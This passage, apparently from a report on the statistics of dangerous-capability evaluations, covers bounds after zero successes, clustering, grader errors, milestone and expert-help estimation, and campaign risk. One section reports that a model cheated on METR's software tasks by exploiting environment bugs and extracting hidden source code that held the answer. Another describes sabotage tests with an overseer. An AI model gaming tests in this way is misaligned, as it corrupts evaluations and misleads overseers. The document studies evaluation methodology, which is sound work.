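(1 − μ) · (1 − μs/(s + 1)) · … · (1 − μs/(s + m − 1))

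The evaluator raises this to the power of the number of tasks and finds the μ at which the result is 5%. For ten tasks with ten failures each, the two methods give these bounds on the average for the family:

| ρ | Design effect | Effective trials | Bound from effective trials | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 2.95% | 2.95% |
| 0.04 | 1.36 | 74 | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 53 | 5.5% | 4.2% |
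| 0.5 | 5.5 | 18 | 15.2% | 10.0% |
| 0.74 | 7.66 | 13 | 20.5% | 15.4% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 25.9% | 25.9% |

The rough method is more cautious here, which may be an advantage because the beta-binomial model assumes that success rates follow a smooth curve. If the AI model instead has the same fair chance at a minority of tasks and no chance at the rest, the bound for ρ = 0.5 is 14.9%, close to the rough method's figure.

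The main difficulty is finding ρ. When every attempt fails, the results do not vary, so they contain no information about how strongly successes would cluster. The usual correction, clustered standard errors, fails for the same reason. These errors, which Miller recommends, widen the error bars according to how strongly results from the same group are correlated. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, they were about three times as large as ordinary standard errors. *evalci* (2026), a software library, computes them from a table of test results. But the calculation uses each result's deviation from the average, and after a hundred failures every deviation is zero, so the error bar has zero width.

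Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) describe this collapse for ordinary standard errors in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They also simulated small tests with related questions and found that, even with a mixture of successes and failures, clustered standard errors gave intervals that missed the true rate too often. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model was reliable at every sample size. This model needs a prior for the average success rate and another for how much tasks differ. The second prior matters a great deal when every trial has failed, because for any given average success rate, that result is more likely if successes are strongly clustered.

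Evaluators can also take ρ from earlier results on similar tasks. The preprint *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this on two benchmarks, one of which was GSM-Symbolic, which makes many variants of each school mathematics problem by changing details in a template. Variants of the same template had a ρ of about 0.74 for the small model Qiu used. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 10 templates instead of 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score rose from 2.7 to 9.2 percentage points. Nominal 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time.

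The other benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of real programming tasks from 12 code repositories. Tasks from the same repository had a ρ of only about 0.04. If dangerous-capability tasks resembled these, clustering would raise the 2.95% bound to about 4%. If they resembled variants of a template, the bound would rise to between 15% and 21%. An evaluator who builds a hundred hacking tasks by changing the passwords and file names in ten originals should expect a bound closer to the second case.

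Qiu estimated ρ on one part of the data and used it to widen the intervals on another. On the tests with few sources, this brought the share of intervals containing the true score back to between 93% and 98%. It worked less well for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where that share was as low as 76%. Qiu included only programming systems that solved between 10% and 90% of the tasks. It is unclear whether a ρ measured on such systems applies to a model that almost always fails, so a developer who uses one should also report the bound for a much higher ρ.

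A hidden fault that affects every trial is a worse form of dependence. Suppose that in 3% of evaluations a broken tool makes every attempt fail. Any model, however capable, then has at least a 3% chance of failing all 100 trials, and the 95% bound after 100 failures rises from 2.95% to 3.8%. If such faults affect 5% of evaluations or more, no number of failures is enough for a 95% bound. Evaluators can reduce this risk by running a known solution through the same environment before and after the trials.

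### When a hundred prompts are one trial

It is harder to tell what counts as one trial when a person is probing the model. An expert might send a hundred prompts in an afternoon, each shaped by the model's last reply. Kaur counts this as one trial because the prompts are neither independent nor alike. The thirtieth prompt depends on how the first 29 failed, and if the expert misunderstood the model early on, all later prompts may share the mistake. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over.

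One failed session therefore gives an upper bound of 95% on the chance of such a session succeeding, and ten separate failed sessions give 25.9%. Treating the hundred prompts from a single afternoon as independent would have given 2.95%.

A single session by a skilled expert can still be strong evidence. In one of Kaur's invented examples, an expert would get harmful output from a dangerous model in 90% of sessions and from an acceptable one in 10%. One failed session by this expert favours the acceptable model about as strongly as 4,400 failed prompts from a fixed list, if a dangerous model responds harmfully to 0.1% of the list and an acceptable one to 0.05%. The strength of the evidence from a session depends on the expert's success rates against both kinds of model rather than on the number of prompts, and someone would have to measure those rates.

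Developers' reports often leave the unit unclear. Kaur gives a historical example, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 held-out prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. With the prompt as the unit, the two-sided 95% interval for the rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive responses, and Anthropic had sampled five per prompt, or 1,640 in all. If a prompt was counted when at least one of its five responses was harmful, there could be anywhere from 4 to 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. The card doesn't give that number, but it reports that about half of the sampled responses were harmful in one of the four cases, so responses to the same prompt were clearly related.

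Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the nine gave enough information to adjust for clustering. A developer could fill most of these gaps by stating the unit, the number of attempts per unit and a value or upper limit for ρ.

### Tests that do not resemble real attacks

Even when trials are independent, a bound applies only to further tasks from the same source as the test tasks, and real attacks come from elsewhere. Poor sampling can make a test unrepresentative even when the whole population is known. In one of his designs, Qiu picked a single repository from SWE-bench Verified and took 40 tasks from it. Only three of the 12 repositories had that many tasks, so tasks from the other nine could never be sampled, and no reweighting could correct for their absence.

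Kaur gives a general argument that a bound on one distribution implies nothing about another. For example, suppose a model can break into a network only if the network runs a certain outdated program, and then always succeeds. If one in 10,000 test networks runs the program, the model will fail 299 trials in a row about 97% of the time. The evaluators will then report an upper bound of 1% on its success rate, which is true of the test networks. But if attackers search for the program, and 99% of the networks they attack run it, the model will succeed in 99% of real attacks.

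To apply the bound to real attacks, evaluators must assume something about how they differ from the test. A simple assumption is that no type of task is more than c times as common in real attacks as in the test. The success rate in real attacks is then at most c times the tested rate. With c = 5, a bound of 2.95% becomes 14.8%, and once c reaches 34 the bound exceeds 100% and is no longer informative. No value of c works if real attacks include a type of task that the test omits. The assumption is also hard to justify when attackers choose their targets.

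Data on real use help only if they cover the relevant kind of use. Kaur compared two well-known sets of adversarial test prompts with 9,089 queries from real users. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the average similarity was 0.18 among the test prompts and 0.057 between the test prompts and the user queries. But most users are not attackers, so the difference does not show that the test prompts are unlike real attacks. Testing that would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

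### Failing an easier but necessary step

Evaluators can sometimes avoid this sampling problem by testing a step that every attack requires. An attack can't succeed more often than that step does, so an upper bound on the step's success rate is also an upper bound on the attack's. The step may also be much safer and cheaper to test. Barnett and Thiergart observe that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, often rely on a similar assumption, that evaluators will see precursor abilities before a model develops the dangerous ones.

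The inference holds only if every route to the harm requires S. Suppose there are three routes, each with its own essential step, and the model fails a hundred independent trials of each step. The evaluators must add the three bounds, because an attacker can take any route. To keep 95% confidence overall, they can compute each bound at 98.3% confidence, which gives 4.0% per route and 12% for the attack. A fourth route that nobody thought of would leave the attack with no bound.

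The test must also be no harder than the step is in a real attack. Luca Righetti's August 2024 blog post, *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, includes an example that is now dated. The start-up Future House had asked models to find the faults in laboratory protocols, and they did far worse than PhD-level researchers. But only the researchers could use tools. As Righetti points out, a model with web search might have done much better, so the failures did not bound what a person with such a model could do.

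An attacker may also be able to get the missing step elsewhere. A novice who can't learn to pipette from a language model could take a laboratory course or hire someone who knows how. The model's failure to teach the skill then limits its contribution to the attack but doesn't prevent the attack from succeeding.

Righetti's argument mainly concerns what happens when models stop failing the easy tests. Models had already matched biology PhD students on difficult written questions, so failure on such questions could no longer provide reassurance. But this did not mean they could guide a layperson through making a virus. Developers responded by gradually making their tests harder. Righetti worried that a model might pass all the existing tests while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify costly precautions.

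He proposed to start from a test that would settle the matter and work backwards. Each non-expert would get $50,000, something like a garage laboratory, and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus. Half would have AI mentors and half would have only the internet. They would have to find the protocol and buy the equipment themselves. The 2025 trial with 153 novices, described earlier, came close to this in some respects but gave participants an equipped laboratory.

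Failure on a harder test is weaker evidence that a model is safe, even though a pass would be stronger evidence of danger. A model that fails to guide a novice through the whole process may still give dangerous help to someone who needs it for only one step. A developer who wants to support an upper bound should therefore look for the easiest step that every relevant attacker needs and that the model still fails, though there may be no such step left as models improve.

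For some capabilities, it is unclear what the necessary steps are. David Duvenaud, who worked with a team at Anthropic on tests for sabotage by AI models, said in a talk, *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* (2024), that it is easy to invent a task that would be frightening if a model could do it, such as guessing someone's password by looking at them. A model that can't do this may still be dangerous. Other tasks are trivial or impossible depending on the set-up. A model can easily mislead someone who doesn't care about the subject, but may never mislead an expert, and nobody knows which of these a real attack would require.

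The team built more realistic settings, in which a person with a real goal worked with the model while an overseer looked for sabotage. They then simulated hundreds of thousands of interactions over a year of use and worked backwards to a threshold for the test. Duvenaud still doubted that the tests measured the hard part. One colleague thought the hard part might be waiting for the right moment to attack, and another mentioned predicting what would look suspicious. If the tests missed the hard part, a model's failure on them would not bound its ability to carry out a large attack.

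### Successes that the grader misses

The formula is also valid only if every recorded failure is a real failure. If a grader misses 20% of successes at random, the 2.95% bound applies to 0.8 times the true success rate, so the bound on the true rate is 2.95% divided by 0.8, or 3.7%. If the grader misses half of successes, the bound doubles to 5.9%.

Evaluators seldom know the grader's miss rate exactly, and they can't measure it from a test in which every trial fails. They can estimate it by planting correct solutions, for example ones written by experts, among the model's attempts. If the grader recognises 40 of 50 planted solutions, its miss rate is probably about 20%, but could plausibly be as high as 34%. Allowing for this uncertainty while keeping 95% confidence overall raises the bound from 3.7% to about 5.5%.

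The correction assumes that the grader is as likely to detect the model's successes as the planted ones. A grader that checks only whether the model opened a particular file will miss every attack that does the same damage without opening that file. Dividing by an average detection rate does not correct for these misses, so people need to read some of the attempts recorded as failures.

Reading only a few transcripts gives little protection against grading errors. If people check 25 of the hundred failures and agree with the grader each time, those 25 trials alone bound the success rate at 11.3%. To use the other 75, the evaluators again have to assume something about how often the grader is wrong. If the transcripts are short enough, checking all hundred and finding no errors restores the 2.95% bound.

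Many evaluators now grade with a language model and justify this by its agreement with human graders. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that such agreement does little to guarantee reliable comparisons between systems. In simulations with numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was often highest when the grading model and the humans agreed almost perfectly. Arawjo recommends having people label a random subset, using it to estimate the grading model's average error, and correcting all the scores accordingly.

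This works well for ordinary scores but less well when successes are rare. If the model grader finds no successes in the full set and people find none in the subset, the estimated correction is zero, even if the grader missed successes outside the subset. A high agreement rate doesn't rule out missed successes either. If 1% of attempts succeed, a grader that labels every attempt a failure will agree with humans 99% of the time while missing every success.

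False alarms matter less to a clean result, since it contains none, but they make clean results harder to get. A grader that scores 1% of failed attempts as successes will produce about three false alarms in 299 trials. Evaluators can review every reported success by hand, which takes little time when there are few, and remove the false ones from the count.

### How to count attempts that cheat

A model can pass a task without showing the ability that the task is meant to test. In June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task it extracted hidden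 source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
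| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The same choice arises when calculating an upper bound on a success rate, though none of these is one. Suppose a model fails 90 of 100 trials without cheating and cheats in the other ten. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gives an upper bound of 2.95%, discarding them gives 3.3%, and counting them as successes gives 16.4%.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense when estimating what the model did within the rules. But it can make an upper bound on ability too low, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the attempts avoids assuming that it couldn't, but requires assuming that the model was no more likely to cheat on tasks it could solve than on those it couldn't. It can also remove the most useful data, as when METR discarded cheating attempts and had no results left for several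 of the long tasks that were most informative about the time horizon.

Counting cheating as success gives the safest bound, though it may be far too high. If the capability is hacking, counting cheating as success may also be the most accurate choice, since finding a hole in the test environment is a form of hacking. It is better to close the hole and rerun the trials. When that isn't possible, evaluators should choose the scoring rule before they see the results and also report the bound under the alternative rules.

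METR did not consider any of its three estimates robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks, and that it did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based these conclusions on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

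## Bounding long tasks by testing their steps

Ruling out a success rate of p₀ at 95% confidence takes about 3/p₀ consecutive failures, which soon becomes too expensive on long tasks. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of computing tasks for AI agents (models that use tools and act in many steps), the average run took 89 minutes and cost $10.80. At that price, ruling out a success rate of 1 in 10,000 takes almost 30,000 failed runs and about $320,000. Ruling out 1 in 10 million would cost about $320 million and take about 5,000 years if the runs were done one at a time.

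In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed ways to estimate such rates without waiting for a success. They tested early Gemini models for dangerous capabilities such as hacking, deception and self-proliferation (a model acquiring resources or setting up its own infrastructure). They had four methods and moved to the next only when the previous one gave no estimate.

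### Four methods, from whole runs to a written solution

The evaluators first run the whole task several times and take the share of runs that succeed:

P(task) ≈ successes / runs

This needs only the assumptions that any pass rate needs, but if every run fails, the estimate is zero.

They then divide the task into milestones, which are intermediate steps that they can test separately. For each milestone, they start the agent in a state where the earlier steps are already complete and record how often it passes. Writing Mᵢ for passing milestone i, the estimate for a task with k milestones is

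P(task) ≈ P(M₁) · P(M₂ | M₁) · … · P(Mₖ | Mₖ₋₁)

This assumes that every successful run passes all the milestones in the given order, and that the agent does about as well from the prepared states as from states it reached by itself.

If the agent never passes some milestone, a human expert helps it. Each time the agent is about to act, the evaluators sample N possible actions from the model and sort them by the probability that the model gives them. The expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. If that action is in position i, the help costs log₂(i(i + 1)) bits, so the first action costs 1 bit, the second 2.6 and the tenth 6.8. Converting the bits back into a probability gives

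P(task) ≈ 1/(i₁(i₁ + 1)) · 1/(i₂(i₂ + 1)) · …

with one factor for each choice the expert made. The formula comes from information theory, in which singling out an option that has probability q takes −log₂ q bits. Phuong and colleagues gave position i a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)), which is a convenient choice because these values add up to one over all positions. The estimate is right only if the model, acting alone, would make the useful choice about that often.

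As a last resort, the evaluators take a solution written by a human and multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to each of its tokens:

P(task) ≈ P(x₁ | c₁) · P(x₂ | x₁, c₂) · …

Here xⱼ is the j-th token of the agent's actions and reasoning in the solution, and cⱼ is everything else the agent would have seen by then, such as instructions and the output of its tools. If the model gives each token of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 99%, the product is 0.004%. At 90% per token, it is about 1 in 10⁴⁶. The product is only a lower bound on the success rate, because the model might solve the task in many other ways. It therefore can't help to show that a capability is absent.

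### Why testing steps gives more precise estimates

Suppose a task has two steps and the model passes each with probability 1/20, so it completes the task on average once in 400 runs. If evaluators make 100 whole runs, about 95 will fail at the first step and provide no information about the second. The chance that all 100 fail is about 78%. If the evaluators instead test each step 100 times, they can expect about five passes at each, and the chance of seeing no passes at one or both steps is only about 1%.

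Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) prove in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, a short workshop paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, that testing steps never increases the variance of the estimate if the milestone assumptions hold. When they simulated the two-step example ten million times, the milestone estimate had 9.5 times less variance than the whole-run estimate. Its standard deviation was about 0.16 percentage points instead of 0.50, around a true rate of 0.25%. Most of the gain comes from the first split, and eight milestones reduce the variance nearly as much as sixteen. The gain is larger when successes are rarer.

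The comparison assumes that 100 tests of each half-length step take about as many resources as 100 whole runs. If evaluators can tell when a run has failed the first step, they can stop it there and do almost twice as many whole runs with the same resources. Testing the steps separately would then reduce the variance by a factor of about 5 instead of 9.5.

### The "Implement paper" bound

Phuong and colleagues applied the milestone method to "Implement paper", a self-proliferation task with four milestones. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten runs at every milestone. The reported upper bound on the chance of completing the task in one run was below 1 in 2,700, at 97.5% credibility and with a separate uniform prior for each step. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026, preprint) reanalyses the same result for repeated attempts.

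Ten failed runs of the whole task would give a 97.5% upper bound of about 31%. The milestone test included more runs, forty for each model, but forty failed runs of the whole task would still give a bound of 8.8%. Reaching a bound of 1 in 2,700 would take about 10,000 straight failures on the whole task. The rest of the difference comes from assuming that the agent must pass four steps whose probabilities multiply.

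This assumption's effect is clearest when the total number of failures is fixed. The table gives 97.5% upper confidence bounds for forty failures split equally among different numbers of steps.

| Steps in the task | Failed runs at each step | Upper bound for the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 8.8% |
| 2 | 20 | 0.78% |
| 4 | 10 | 1 in 16,600 |
| 8 | 5 | 1 in 276 million |

Evaluators who split each of the four steps in two could lower the bound by a factor of more than 16,000 without running the model more often. They should therefore fix the list of steps before seeing results, and be able to defend each step as unavoidable for the agent. If only two of the four steps in "Implement paper" were unavoidable, the twenty failures at those two would give a bound of 2.8%.

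The bound also depends on how the evaluators combine the steps. The four-step figure in the table is lower than the published one because it is a confidence bound on all four steps together, whereas the published bound averages over the priors. An evaluator could also bound each step separately, at a level strict enough for all four bounds to hold at once, and multiply the bounds. This would give only 2.5% from the same forty failures.

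Multiplying the steps' success rates also requires that no common cause makes the steps succeed together. A low average success rate on each step isn't enough, as Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out. Suppose that in 8.8% of runs the model happens to adopt a good way of working and passes every step, while in all other runs it passes none. Each step tested alone then succeeds 8.8% of the time, and so does the whole task. Forty tests of single steps would all fail 2.5% of the time, as would forty runs of the whole task, so testing the steps would give no tighter bound on the task.

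Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by starting each later step from one of the model's own successful runs at the earlier steps. If the transcript shows the good way of working, the model may continue with it. But if the model fails every run at the first step, the evaluators have to write the starting states themselves, as Phuong and colleagues did.

### Checking the estimates on ten tasks

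Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method on tasks that a model could complete often enough that they could measure its success rate directly. They chose ten tasks in which each step builds on the one before, including puzzles, calculations and short programs. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o for six tasks and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo for the other four. Both models are now long out of date, but this matters little when testing the statistical method.

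For each task, the researchers made 100 whole runs and 100 runs at each milestone. Each run at a milestone after the first continued from a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous milestone. The researchers instructed the agent to submit an answer at each milestone and limited each whole run to 30 messages.

They then graded the whole runs under two rules. The strict rule required the agent to submit the correct answer at every milestone, in the right order, while the other required only a correct final answer.

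| Task | Steps | Whole runs, every step in order | Whole runs, final answer only | Milestone estimate | Upper end of 97.5% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 2 | 1% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Debugging program | 2 | 30% | 40% | 36.4% | 45.2% |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 20% | 25% | 17.6% | 23.2% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 72% | 76% | 66.6% | 75.3% |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 38% | 48% | 31.7% | 39.8% |
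| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 46% | 79% | 39.2% | 47.7% |
| Food sales | 2 | 73% | 95% | 76.9% | 84.4% |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 27% | 29% | 24.8% | 32.8% |
| Freon volume | 2 | 58% | 91% | 55.6% | 64.9% |
| Double then double | 8 | 96% | 96% | 95.2% | 96.6% |

The method worked well under the strict rule, with the measured success rate inside the 97.5% interval for nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the measured rate was outside the interval for seven tasks, always above it. Two of the seven, "Marathon pace" and "Collatz sequence", were narrow misses that could be due to chance, because the measured rates are estimates from 100 runs. The other five misses were clearer. For example, GPT-4o got the right final answer to "Freon volume" in 91% of runs, while the upper end of the interval was 65%.

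The one exception under the strict rule was "Agent script", where the agent must change a simple program, run it, and change it again based on the output. Only seven of 100 runs passed the first step, all with poor solutions, and the second-step runs had to build on these. When the researchers started the second step from a human-written solution instead, the estimate for the task rose about fortyfold, from 0.1% to 4.3%. The measured rate of 1% doesn't show which estimate is better, because it comes from a single success, and a model with a true rate of 0.3% would succeed at least once in 100 runs about 26% of the time.

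### Successes that the milestones leave out

The milestone estimate is too low when agents can succeed in ways that the evaluators did not plan for:

P(success) = P(success by the planned steps) + P(success in any other way)

The milestones estimate only the first term, while an upper bound has to cover both.

Sometimes the agent can take the steps in a different order. In Phuong and colleagues' "Build product" task, the second milestone was to sign up for an online service and the third was to install a piece of software, but an agent could easily install the software first. Similarly, someone fixing several bugs in a program can usually start with any of them.

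An agent may also skip a step. One of the ten tasks had a step with 12 possible answers, so a model that had failed the previous step could still guess the right one. Suppose a model passes the previous step 5% of the time, always answers correctly after passing it, and guesses after failing it. The milestone estimate would be 5%, although the model would answer correctly about 13% of the time.

Other successes come from approaches nobody foresaw. For example, the researchers expected the agent to calculate a speed in kilometres per hour, but it used marathons per hour. An agent can also complete a step without the grader noticing. Some agents forgot to submit an intermediate answer or wrote it in the wrong format, and some correctly guessed the output of a long program without running it.

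Leaving out these successes matters more when the planned route rarely works. If an agent succeeds by the planned steps once in 2,700 runs and by some other route once in 100, its success rate is about 28 times the milestone estimate. In the test by Højmark and colleagues, most success rates were above 25%, because measuring very low rates would have cost too much. They also chose tasks that suited the method, and they expect it to do worse on more complex ones.

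They did think it suited another of DeepMind's tasks, setting up a Bitcoin wallet. The agent has to download the software, create a wallet and generate an address, and it is hard to see how else it could do this. But Phuong and colleagues said they found it difficult to define milestones for a computer worm, because its progress depends heavily on the language model it queries.

Describing the steps to the agent can also make the task easier. In a biological task, for instance, choosing the right experiment might be harder than doing it, so an agent that is given the experiment may pass later steps that it would never have reached alone. This error at least makes an upper bound too high rather than too low, unless choosing the experiment is itself a milestone that the agent could pass in some other way.

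### Why bits of expert help don't give a success rate

The expert method does not need planned steps, and it can uncover useful actions that the model would rarely choose on its own. But Højmark and colleagues found that its estimates had little relation to how often the model succeeded. They sampled 16 actions at each step and averaged three runs for each task, leaving out runs that failed even with the expert's help.

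The worst error was on the easiest task, "Double then double", in which the agent submits the number 1, doubles it, submits the result, and so on for eight steps. The model succeeded in 96% of whole runs, but the expert method gave an estimate of 0.4%. Each choice multiplies the estimate by at most one half, so the formula gives 0.4% even if the expert accepts the model's first suggestion all eight times. "Agent script", which the model completed only 3% of the time, got a higher estimate of 0.8%.

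This kind of estimate resembles importance sampling, a standard technique for studying rare events. The researcher samples in a way that makes the event more common, and must then weight each result by p/q, where p is the result's natural probability and q is its probability under the altered sampling. At a step where almost every action would make progress, the expert changes very little and the weight should be close to one, but the bit formula gives one half or less.

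No general table can convert the number of bits a task needs into the model's success rate. Suppose an evaluator adds trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", to the end of an easy task that needs few bits. Each step adds at least one bit but hardly changes the success rate. With enough of these steps, the easy task needs about as many bits as a hard one, although the model still completes it far more often. The evaluator therefore can't infer the success rate from the number of bits alone.

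A different rule for assigning bits might reduce the problem, but the researchers doubted that any rule would eliminate it. The result would also depend on which expert was choosing, and the method gives a single estimate with no confidence interval.

### The Expert Completion Ratio

The same researchers proposed an alternative called the Expert Completion Ratio. At each step, the expert again looks at several possible actions, but counts how many would make progress and then continues with the best one. If 3 of 10 actions would make progress, the estimated success rate for that step is 30%. Multiplying the rates for all steps gives an estimated success rate for the task, and the Bayesian calculation from the milestone method also gives an upper value.

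The choice of prior for each step matters because a run can have many steps. With a uniform prior, a step at which all ten actions make progress gets an estimated success rate of 11/12. A task with twenty such steps would then get an estimate of only 18%. The researchers therefore used a much weaker prior, which still allowed a slight chance of failure at such steps.

The results were usually much closer to the measured success rates than those of the bit method, though they come from only three runs per task:

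| Task | Whole runs, final answer only | Estimate from bits | Expert Completion Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 3% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Debugging program | 40% | 5.0% | 29.8% |
| Scavenger hunt | 79% | 0.4% | 36.7% |
| Fibonacci square | 29% | 1.7% | 36.6% |
| Freon volume | 91% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| Double then double | 96% | 0.4% | 98.4% |

The new method still underestimated the success rate on eight of the ten tasks, so its estimates for those tasks were not valid upper bounds. One likely reason is that it treats every action that doesn't make progress as a permanent failure, whereas an agent can often notice a mistake and correct it. If 30% of actions make progress at each of five steps, and the agent recovers from half of its mistakes, the method would estimate a success rate of 0.24%, but the true rate would be about 12%. This problem is likely to grow as models get better at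 correcting themselves.

The method also assumes that all useful actions lead to equally good positions. If five of ten actions make progress at the first step, the expert follows only the best one. The success rate measured at the second step therefore applies only after that action, and might be lower after the other four. The researchers expected this to make the estimate too high, which would be the safer error, but it is not guaranteed to outweigh the underestimate that comes from ignoring an agent's ability to recover from mistakes. They concluded that only whole runs could so far provide a reliable upper bound for realistic tasks, and advised against using the other methods for critical decisions.

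### When later work finds that whole runs do worse

Research on programming agents since then has often found the opposite error, with agents doing much better on single steps than on long runs. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, tested agents on 98 milestones from the history of seven software projects. When agents started each milestone from a correct version of the code, they scored over 80%. When they had to keep building on their own work, the best score was 38%, because early bugs accumulated and spoiled later steps. (These scores combine how many new features work with how much old code the agent broke, so they are not success rates.)

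Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, report a similar result on another benchmark, ChainSWE. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when earlier fixes were correct, but 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier changes. Almost half of the later failures were on bugs that the same agents had fixed from a correct starting state.

For an upper bound, this is the safer kind of error. If prepared starting states make the steps easier, the milestone estimate will be too high. The ten-task experiment went the other way because an agent could reach the right answer without following the planned steps. Evaluators therefore need to know which effect is larger for the task in question, and Peng and colleagues propose a measure for this:

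ln(success rate predicted from steps / success rate in whole runs)

The horizon residual is the natural log of the ratio of the success rate predicted from the steps to the observed success rate on whole runs. If an agent passes each of four steps 80% of the time, its predicted success rate on the whole task is 41%. If it completes only 10% of whole runs, the residual is 1.41, and a bound based on the steps would err on the safe side. A negative residual means that whole runs succeed more often than the steps predict, so such a bound could be too low.

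Evaluators can't measure the residual when every whole run fails. If the predicted success rate is close to zero, whole runs will almost certainly fail whether the prediction is accurate or a hundred times too low. Evaluators could measure the residual on easier tasks or with a more capable model, but they would then have to assume that it also applies to the original task and model.

Peng and colleagues also advise against simply multiplying step rates when an agent can retry a step or recover from an error. In the two-step example, the model passed each step with probability 1/20, so multiplying gives a success rate of one in 400. But if a whole run leaves time for twenty independent tries at each step, the model will pass each step about 64% of the time and complete the task in about 41% of runs. The step tests must allow as many tries as a whole run does, or the evaluators must simulate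 the retries.

Averaging over tasks before multiplying can cause another error. Suppose an agent independently passes each of the two steps in one task 90% of the time, and each of the two steps in another task 10% of the time. It completes 81% of runs on the first task and 1% on the second, for an average of 41%. If evaluators first average the step rates to 50% and then multiply, they get 25%.

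### Partial credit and what it can tell evaluators

Several recent benchmarks give agents credit for completing part of a task, which provides information even when nearly every run fails. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, the strongest of 17 models passed 28.3% of the tasks, and the average model passed 6.4%. Automatic checks on subtasks showed how far each run got. But a score for partial progress is not a probability of success and can't serve as a bound on one.

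In AISI's 32-step network attack, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps but never finished. If the steps had to be done in order and were equally hard, and each run ended at the first failure, a model with that average would finish about 22% of the time. But a model that always completed the first 16 steps and could never do the seventeenth would have the same average and never finish. Evaluators need to know where each run stopped to tell these cases apart.

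The success rate for a step can be based on very little data. *ColorBench* (2025), a benchmark of tasks on mobile phones, calculates the success rate for each kind of step using only the runs that reached it. This avoids counting a failure at a step the agent never tried, but few runs may reach the later steps, and those that do may be unusually good. If all ten runs in a hacking test fail while installing a tool, they provide no evidence about whether the model could have used the tool to break in.

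*Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) recommends checking whether an agent reached the point where it needed the capability being tested. If the agent got stuck earlier, a bound on the whole task is still valid as long as attackers would get stuck there too. But if the agent got stuck installing a tool that an attacker could install by hand, the evaluators would need to test the model again with the tool already installed.

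Partial credit can also count unplanned routes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, has about 27 checkpoints per task and checks them all against the computer's final state, so an agent gets credit whatever order it worked in. Deng and colleagues instead record which milestones depend on which others, so that agents can do independent ones in any order. Neither method accounts for an attacker who reaches the same harmful goal without passing any of the listed checkpoints.

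Measures of progress like these might be more useful for finding rare successes than for calculating a bound directly. Højmark and colleagues suggest adapting methods from physics and chemistry, such as weighted ensemble sampling. Evaluators would start many runs, copy those that had made the most progress, and drop some of the others. Each copy would carry a share of the original run's weight, so that the final estimate still reflected how often the model would succeed without any copying. This could work without human-written starting states or a fixed order of steps. But evaluators would need to recognise early progress on routes they had not planned for. If no run succeeded, the estimate would again be zero.

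## From one attempt to many attempts

After 520 trials with no successes, evaluators can rule out a success rate above 0.57% per attempt with 95% confidence. The campaign formula gives the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts as 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the success rate per attempt. At a rate of 0.57%, which the trials don't rule out, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts would have a 99.7% chance of succeeding at least once.

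After n failures, the bound on p satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = α, so the upper bound on the chance of success over the whole campaign is

1 − α^(N/n)

Only the ratio of N to n matters. If the attacker makes as many attempts as the evaluators did, the bound is 95%, whether both made ten attempts or ten thousand. To get a low bound, the evaluators need far more trials than the attacker has attempts:

| Upper bound on success over the campaign | Failed trials per attempt in the campaign | Failed trials for a campaign of 1,000 attempts |
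|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 4,300 |
| 10% | 28 | 28,400 |
| 1% | 298 | 298,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,994 | 3 million |

At $168 per run, the median cost on AISI's "Zero Energy" simulation, 298,000 runs would cost about $50 million.

The 99.7% is a worst case that the data can't exclude, not a prediction. An analyst who started from the uniform prior and averaged over the success rates still plausible after 520 failures would put the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts at about 66%, which is still too high to call safe.

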